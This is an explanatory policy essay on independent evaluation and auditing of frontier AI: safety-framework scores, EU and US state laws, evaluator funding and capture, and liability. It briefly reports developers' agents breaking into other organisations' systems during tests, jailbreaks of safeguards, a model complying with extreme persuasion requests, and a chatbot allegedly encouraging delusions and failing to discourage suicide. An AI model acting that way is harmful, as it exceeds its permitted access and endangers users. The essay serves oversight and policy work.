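Developers probably fix some problems privately. The British and American government institutes have found problems before release that developers then fixed. UK AISI describes itself as a "constructive partner" to developers, giving them feedback as well as checking their claims. When an institute reports a flaw privately and the developer fixes it before launch, the finding may never be published. The study's sample could therefore over-represent problems that were never fixed.

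A public response doesn't prove that a problem is gone, either. OpenAI said its own external red-teaming had confirmed that GPT-5.5's repaired safeguards blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking, but Transformer reported that AISI couldn't verify this. In reply to the 2026 election test, Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers, a claim that is even harder to assess without new results on the same questions.

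Retesting provides better evidence than announcements do. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) retested an earlier finding that leading models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. The newer GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests on extreme topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any persuasion request, without any tricks from the testers. The problem therefore remained at Google, but the retest doesn't show whether the earlier finding caused the improvement at OpenAI and Anthropic.

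The Belfer Center researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in a way that outsiders can attribute and verify. That is still a serious problem for a hospital or a regulator, which can't rely on a fix it can't know about.

### What companies have promised to do

Many developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which explain how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. These are the obvious place for a company to commit to acting on outside findings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one it meets to the highest standard. The table shows the latest overall scores and those for risk governance, which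 covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

| Company | Overall | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% |
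| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 75% |

The last row shows an imaginary company that adopts the best practice found at any of the 12 companies on each criterion. It would score 54% overall, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues take this as a sign that companies could promise much more than they do. Their argument is convincing for governance, since other industries have long used boards and auditors.

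The 54% is probably a somewhat high estimate of what is achievable. Scoring involves judgement, and taking the highest of 12 scores on each criterion also selects for errors in the companies' favour. The best score on 16 of the 65 criteria came from a company outside the five leading developers. Such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write the framework that came third.

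All 12 companies scored 0% on committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed on publication terms with their embedded evaluators, but those agreements don't cover anyone else.

Vague wording makes many of the other commitments hard to enforce. In February 2025, xAI's draft framework committed the company to having outside red teams test its safeguards. The August version says only that xAI "may" give vetted red teams unredacted versions of its publications, so the company could refuse all outside testing of its safeguards without violating that provision. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

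Under some frameworks, companies also judge a model's risk relative to what competitors' models can do. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a dangerous scenario possible, so the company could answer a finding that its model helps hackers by pointing out that a rival's model does too. One argument for this approach is that a company that holds back alone may lose customers to a less careful one without making anyone safer. But if every company uses the same rule, one company lowering its standards can lead the others to lower theirs.

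Even a clear finding may not reach anyone with a duty to act on it. One version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that oversaw safety decisions, but the next refers only to an "appropriate governance function". OpenAI's framework makes its leadership "responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments can complement the work of companies' internal teams "where appropriate". On this model, the company decides what to do with an evaluator's advice.

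The scores measure written promises, and a company's practice can be worse or better than what it promises. xAI released Grok 4 without a model report, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Another company might do careful work that it never describes in public. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell these cases apart without independent audits.

The scores also predate a major change at Anthropic. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic (2026) said the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It also published its reasons for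 the change at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with unexplained changes elsewhere. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has a section on how outsiders review its risk reports, including how the company selects the reviewers and what access they get.

Outsiders may therefore find it easier to check Anthropic's reasoning, but they can no longer hold it to a promise to stop. They also have to track which promises apply, because by July the company was on its fifth version of the policy in under five months. That month, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that companies' frameworks still lacked clear thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

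### Making a company answer

The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. For the chatbot that stops naming sources of help, such a procedure might work like this:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Response | Within 30 days, the developer commits to a fix by a stated date, disputes the finding with evidence, or explains why it accepts the risk |
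| Dispute | Both sides' arguments go on a record, and a second evaluator repeats the test |
| Retest | The evaluator runs 300 new conversations on the updated app, plus some with users who are sad but in no danger |
| Escalation | If the developer misses the deadline or the app fails the retest, the case goes to the company's board, and then to a public authority |

Thirty days is only an example. A flaw that lets users get help with a weapon needs a faster response, while retraining a model could take longer than a month. Some details have to stay confidential until the fix is ready, but the public record could still show that a serious finding exists, when the developer received it, and whether the case is open.

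Developers need a real opportunity to dispute findings, because evaluators make mistakes and changing a chatbot in response to a false alarm could make it worse. Reed and colleagues sent their draft assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered the objections before finalising the assessments. If the two sides still disagree, as METR and Anthropic did over the early warning threshold, publishing both positions is more useful than a compromise.

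An evaluator retesting a chatbot has to use new conversations, or the developer could pass by training the chatbot on the old ones. The evaluator also needs the same access as before, which the developer might be slow to grant after an embarrassing report. If the developer has replaced the model in the meantime, the evaluator should test the replacement rather than close the case as out of date.

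Escalating to the board only helps if the board can overrule management. OpenAI's framework lets the board reverse a decision, and Naver's gives it the final say, but nine of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on having a board committee that oversees risk. Transluce's full findings already go to a board committee under its agreement with OpenAI, which shows that escalating to the board is practical. Directors must still consider the company's interests, so the most serious cases also need a route to someone outside the company.

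The amount of work wouldn't be a good reason for developers to refuse to answer outside findings. The 179 significant findings in the Belfer Center study came from 42 months of published reports, or about four a month across all developers. The monthly number is probably rising as more outsiders run tests, but companies with billions of dollars in revenue could afford to answer many more.

A voluntary version would be much weaker, because a developer could miss the deadline and refuse the retest without penalty. Evaluators who depend on that developer for access might also hesitate to escalate a case. Still, a public list of open cases would let customers see which companies leave serious findings unanswered, and researchers could count confirmed fixes instead of searching for announcements.

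## How laws and regulators use independent evaluations

Suppose an evaluator finds that a homework chatbot names no source of help in 12% of long conversations about self-harm, and the company ignores the report. What happens next depends on the law, which can give an evaluation weight in five ways:

- A duty to test. The company breaks the law if it doesn't have the test done, whatever the result.
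- A condition of release. The company can't offer the chatbot to the public until it passes.
- Evidence. A regulator or an injured person uses the result to help prove that the company misled or harmed people.
- A defence. The company uses a good result to argue that it took reasonable care.
- A requirement of buyers or insurers. A school won't buy the chatbot, or an insurer won't cover it, without the test.

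By December 2026, the EU and Illinois had made testing a legal duty, and California and Connecticut had passed laws on how an outside assessment counts in court. None of the American laws described here requires a model to pass an outside test before release.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. The Act doesn't specify who does the testing. The requirement to use outside evaluators comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means.

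Signatories to the Code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. The Code has two exceptions. A company can skip the independent tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through a full assessment. It can also skip them if it searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In that second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

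The second exception is understandable, because few organisations can do this work, but a company could exploit it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept and then saying it could not find one. That excuse would be less believable if there were more evaluators. The European think tank interface recommended that the EU and its member states increase the supply through competitions, grants and government testing bodies.

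Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models. Unlike METR at Anthropic or Apollo at OpenAI, these experts wouldn't need the company's invitation.

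The Commission may soon use these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Neither company disputes that its agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests, but nobody has established that this violated EU law. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think an exemption for research puts this kind of testing outside the Act. If they are right, the Commission could act on the models a company sells but not on the tests that caused the damage.

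METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in could help the Commission establish what OpenAI's agents did. It would be much less useful for judging OpenAI's safeguards, because the agreed terms excluded them.

### Laws and bills in the United States

The table compares the EU's rules with the main American laws and proposals.

| Law or proposal | Who it covers | What the evaluator checks | Who approves the evaluator | Consequence of failure |
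|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk that signed the Code | Systemic risks | No licence; the Code sets qualifications | The Commission can restrict a model or fine a company that breaks the Act |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the law, every year from 2028 | No named body; auditors must be competent and financially independent | The attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the law |
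| California SB 813 | Companies that volunteer | Risks of an AI system or model | Government Operations Agency | None automatically; an audit can count in a lawsuit |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (pilot) | Companies that volunteer | Risks of an AI system, against state standards | Department of Consumer Protection | The company doesn't get the help in civil cases that a verified company can |
| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | Very large frontier developers | Control of catastrophic risks, every six months | Department of Commerce | None yet, since it isn't law |
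| Anthropic's draft bill (proposed) | Frontier developers | Catastrophic risks | No licence | The government could block a model if it convinced a court of an imminent catastrophe |

The strictest of the enacted American laws is Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. California and New York already required large developers to publish safety information and report incidents. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that Illinois went further by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Penalties are up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

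The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, including its requirement to have a safety framework. Compliance is easier to check than a model's safety, and the audit means someone outside the company will review whether it keeps its written promises. But many promises in current frameworks are so vague that an auditor can do little with them. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the bill gave private individuals no right to sue under it, so enforcement depends on state officials.

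California's SB 813 takes the opposite approach, setting rules for evaluators without requiring anyone to use them. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for approving independent verification organisations. Applicants will have to describe their qualifications, benchmarks and methods. The agency must also write procedures for suspending organisations for problems such as misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity. Approved organisations must report each year on their methods and on any funding changes that affect their independence.

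An earlier version of SB 813, written by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have created a commission to set minimum standards for complying with the law and more advanced ones for safety, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Legislators removed the commission and both sets of standards in August. The software industry group BSA welcomed the change but still called the law premature. McNerney's office describes what remains as a "voluntary flexible framework".

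Governor Gavin Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, at about the same time, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The law creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Auditors have until 2029 to register. California may go further. Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend in November whether the state should require frontier developers to allow embedded evaluators.

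Connecticut's pilot, which legislators passed in May 2026, is smaller but covers complete AI systems as well as the models inside them. The state can approve up to five verification organisations. Kalkar and colleagues report that a company verified by one of these organisations can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases, which gives companies a reason to volunteer.

The FRONTIER AI Act has sponsors from both parties in Congress. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI also backs it. Another proposal, a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have CAISI license evaluators to audit frontier models twice a year. It would also override some state AI laws and protect the evaluators from lawsuits unless they commit wilful misconduct. That protection would make it safer for evaluators to report bad news but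 leave people with little recourse against a careless one.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill, which Politico published in October. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

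Requiring the government to convince a court protects a company from an arbitrary ban. The weakness is the word "imminent", because an evaluation can show that a model would give useful help with a cyberattack but can rarely show that someone is about to launch one. A government that had to prove an imminent catastrophe might lose even with excellent evidence of a dangerous capability.

The White House and leading developers have agreed to a voluntary accord that includes independent assessments. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the accord has a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. That question needs an answer, although her company sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements.

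### Who approves and pays evaluators

The two most common models for independent evaluation are financial auditing and bank examination. In a financial audit, a listed company chooses and pays an accounting firm, which checks its accounts and publishes an opinion. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit under government supervision, inspects the firms' work. Congress created the board by law in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, and the same law barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

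A bank examiner works for a regulator. The bank can't choose or refuse the examiner, and the regulator can order the bank to change its behaviour. But the public sees little of this, because examination reports are generally confidential. By contrast, in its work at Anthropic, METR can publish its conclusions but can't make the company do anything. A good AI law could combine an examiner's powers with an auditor's duty to publish.

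Kalkar and colleagues fear that AI companies that choose their own evaluators could shop around for a favorable result, as banks could with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

This kind of shopping can get an unsafe product a pass even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose an unsafe chatbot has a 20% chance of passing any one evaluator's assessment. That is its chance of passing if a public body assigns the evaluator. If the company can instead try all five evaluators in a state like Connecticut and publish only the best result, the chance of at least one pass rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, assuming the evaluators' errors are independent. SB 813 doesn't prevent this. It forbids making payment depend on the result, but lets the company pay an evaluator at market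 rates.

Kalkar and colleagues propose dividing the work between several institutions. One body would approve evaluators and inspect their work, but would not do evaluations. A separately run fund would collect compulsory fees from AI companies, assign an evaluator to each case and pay for the evaluation. An arbitration authority would make binding decisions on access to information, and a panel of other approved evaluators would review disputed findings.

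For the homework chatbot, the fund might assign a team with clinicians. If the team asks for logs of long conversations and the company offers a summary instead, the arbitrator decides whether the summary is good enough. If the company disputes the 12% figure, the panel reviews it with money that neither the company nor the first evaluator controls.

Evaluators would be approved for specific kinds of work, so an organisation that is good at testing classroom tutors couldn't automatically test hacking skills. The approving body would inspect a random sample of evaluations, the most consequential ones, and any that drew credible complaints. Evaluators would have to redo weak analyses at their own expense, and they couldn't get new work after serious or repeated failures.

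Compulsory fees have a good precedent. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the government's review of their medicines, but the government still decides whether to approve them. A voluntary fund is less secure. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Because of the trust, Meta doesn't control the board's contracts, but the board still relies on Meta to replenish the fund.

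Other proposals share some of these ideas. The Federation of American Scientists wants a clearinghouse that would handle both approval and funding, while Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pool their money. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms help regulate themselves. Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating an industry standards body. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that industry funding of such a body would immediately raise concerns about conflicts of interest.

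Kalkar and colleagues' design is better than a voluntary pool because a company couldn't withdraw its money or pick a friendlier evaluator. But it would take years to build, and the fund could become slow or overly cautious. Lawmakers could begin with the easiest part by requiring companies to disclose every assessment they commission, including the ones they abandon. Disclosure would reveal when companies shop around for a favorable evaluator, even while they can still choose their own.

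### What an auditor can be sure of

A law that requires an "audit" also needs to specify how thorough it must be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- AAL-1: The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly assesses particular systems. This is the best current practice.
- AAL-2: The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the whole company.
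- AAL-3: The auditor takes still less on trust and examines the full range of relevant systems, internal processes and risks.
- AAL-4: The auditor has enough evidence to rule out any significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, so no company could comply with a law that required proof it was hiding nothing. They want research and trials to make such audits possible.

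The level measures how confident the auditor can be, not how safe the company is. An AAL-2 audit could conclude, with good evidence, that a company's controls are terrible. A company that advertised its "AAL-2 audit" without stating the conclusion would mislead its customers.

Brundage and colleagues also think each conclusion should state the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. An annual audit fits this idea badly because a developer might replace its main model several times in a year. Brundage and colleagues would therefore combine periodic reviews of slow-changing matters, such as governance, with extra reviews after a major release or incident and automated monitoring in between.

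### Buyers and insurers

Buyers can demand an evaluation without waiting for a new law. A school district could refuse to buy a homework chatbot until an independent evaluator had tested it with children's accounts. Such requirements are a promising way to cover everyday harms, because the buyer knows who will use the system and for what. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require frontier AI audits in their own purchasing, with the strongest requirements for areas such as health and defence.

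The buyer has to secure the evaluator's access before signing the contract. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which relied on an outside developer for data about an algorithm it used. When state auditors asked for information, the agency couldn't supply complete and credible data in time.

Buyers also need evaluation results they can compare. OpenAI has published a blueprint for federal law that includes outside audits and conditions that companies must meet before selling to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, objects that the blueprint presents these duties as a list, although they have to happen in sequence and the most important ones depend on steps it doesn't mention. An official can't sensibly reject a model for failing an audit if nobody has decided who may perform the audit or what counts as failure.

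Insurers have a direct financial interest in finding out which AI systems are dangerous, but only if their policies cover the damage. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and to require frontier developers that sell to governments to carry insurance that explicitly covers those risks. An insurer that might have to pay for harm caused by a chatbot's bad medical advice would have good reason to ask how often the chatbot gives such advice.

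### Evidence against a company

Two sets of American proceedings could now use evaluations. According to CBS News, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. Such an inquiry is not an accusation. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, following a suit by Florida in June, Tech Policy Press reported. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

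An evaluation is most useful for checking whether a company's statement was true. *Liability Rules and Standards*, published by NTIA, a US technology policy agency, cites a 2015 case in which the FTC accused app sellers of deceiving people by claiming that an algorithm could measure features of skin moles in phone photographs. An evaluator could test that claim by giving the app photographs of moles that specialists had already measured.

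The claim "safe for children" is much harder to test. Lawyers would first have to establish what OpenAI said, when it said it, and what a reasonable parent would have understood. An evaluator would then need results for the version that children were using at the time. A test of today's ChatGPT can't show how a model from early 2025 behaved, so transcripts that outsiders saved in 2025 could be more useful than a larger study done now. If OpenAI still has the old version, a court might order it to let both sides' experts test it with the settings and safeguards it had then.

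A company's own test results may be the most revealing, because they can show what it knew. In OpenAI's test, only about 40% of the early 2025 default model's replies about self-harm met the company's standard. If OpenAI had such a result when it made a public promise about safety, the states could argue that it knew about the problem. OpenAI could reply that the test conversations were unusually hard. If it ran the test only later, the result wouldn't show what it knew when it made the promise. Regulators, unlike outside evaluators, can use subpoenas to find out when a company ran its tests.

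Showing that a chatbot caused a particular injury requires evidence about that case, which a benchmark doesn't provide. Suppose a benchmark establishes that a chatbot mishandles 2% of conversations about suicide, and a teenager who used the chatbot dies by suicide. To show that it mishandled his conversations and that he would have lived if it had responded well, his family would need the conversations themselves and evidence about the rest of his life. The benchmark could help them argue that the company should have foreseen the danger.

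An evaluator who testifies also has to defend their method. American federal judges can exclude expert evidence that rests on unreliable methods, and they may ask whether anyone has tested the method and what its error rate is. An evaluator who used an AI scorer without checking it against human graders would have no good answer. A plan written before the test, complete transcripts and an honest margin of error would help in court for the same reasons they help other researchers.

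If a company tells customers that independent evaluators have checked a product, but the evaluators checked a different version, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive even though no law required the check.

### Evaluators who don't want to offend

The strongest reason to doubt all these schemes is that the industry could capture the evaluators. Johnson's CalMatters article, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), covers California's growing reliance on evaluators. In the fuller version that Lost Coast Outpost republished, state legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who supported both auditor laws, says evaluators have told her they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in". She asked what they avoid saying as a result.

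This is second-hand and names no evaluator, but it fits the incentives. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) adds that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's 12 members share funders and people with one another and with the industry. For example, a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce, and the head of Guidelight, another Forum member, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. These connections don't prove bias, but they make agreement among several members weaker evidence, because those members may share assumptions.

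California's law deals with only part of this. It requires evaluators to manage conflicts of interest and prohibits the companies they assess from controlling them. It also requires the state to include engineers from competing AI companies in the working groups that help develop the standards. Engineers should be included because they know what is feasible, but the state will need enough clinicians, consumer groups and independent researchers to outvote them.

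The best protection against capture is to take away the company's power to invite, pay and reject evaluators. The Commission's power to appoint experts removes the company's control over access, and a compulsory fund would remove its control over payment. Neither would remove friendships or the hope of a well-paid job at a developer, so evaluators also need waiting periods before they can take such jobs. Regulators can also become too friendly with an industry, which is a reason to publish their findings and let others challenge them.

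### Passes that protect the wrong party

An approval scheme could also leave injured people worse off. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

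Suppose a chatbot passes an assessment for help with biological weapons, and a family later sues over its advice to a suicidal teenager. The pass should carry no weight in that lawsuit, because the evaluator tested for something else. California's SB 813 allows for this by making an audit under the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so a jury can consider the audit along with what it left out. Under SB 813, failing to meet a standard also doesn't by itself make a company liable.

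A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, shows how an approval can replace scrutiny. The Illinois General Assembly's text would treat a developer with a suitable safety protocol as complying with one of the bill's requirements if the developer agreed to follow the EU's Code or made a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. This would save companies from doing the same work twice, but it would make Illinois depend on rules that its legislators can't change, including the Code's exceptions.

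Some legal benefit is probably necessary while assessments are voluntary, since few companies would pay for one that could only hurt them. Treating the assessment as one piece of evidence is a reasonable benefit, but immunity is not, because a company that can't lose a lawsuit has much less reason to fix what the evaluator missed.

### Writing immature methods into law

The Center for Democracy and Technology's companion article, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), points out that researchers still find it very hard to build evaluations that measure what they are supposed to. They also struggle to predict how people will use a system, and disagree about which risks matter most. These problems lend some support to the complaint by BSA, an industry lobby, that California acted too early. When benchmarks for the same harm rank models differently, a legislator who chose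 one benchmark would also be deciding which models rank highest.

Lawmakers should be careful about what they require while evaluation methods are immature, but they needn't wait for perfect tests. They can already require a competent evaluator, adequate access, a written plan and an honest account of the evaluation's limits. Kalkar and colleagues would add duties gradually as researchers validate methods for particular questions, and would require evaluators to say when no reliable method exists. Ohio's proposed licensing of verification organisations includes a useful provision of this kind, which would let the state withdraw a licence when an evaluator's methods become obsolete.

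The cost of a thorough evaluation might be trivial for OpenAI but ruinous for a company with ten employees. Illinois avoids this problem by exempting developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less, but revenue doesn't measure danger, and a small company could release a very capable model. Requirements based on what a system can do and how people use it would match the danger more accurately, and fees could rise with a company's size.

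Companies of every size would also save money if one audit satisfied several governments. Under SB 813, the state must accept equivalent reports where practicable. *AI Audits*, a memo comparing the EU's Code with American state bills, proposes using the report companies prepare under the Code as the common record, with additions for each state. A common record makes sense for facts about how a model works, but an English-language test of American crisis services would still be of little use to a French regulator.

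The same caution applies to passing scores. If a law required chatbots to score 90% on a named benchmark, developers would train for that benchmark, and legislators might take years to replace it after it stopped distinguishing safe systems from unsafe ones. A better law would name the harm and the people at risk, then have an approved evaluator choose new, private test items and explain the choice. This would give evaluators more discretion, and companies could fairly complain if two evaluators applied different standards. Regulators could address this by having both score the same sample of conversations and publishing how often they disagree.
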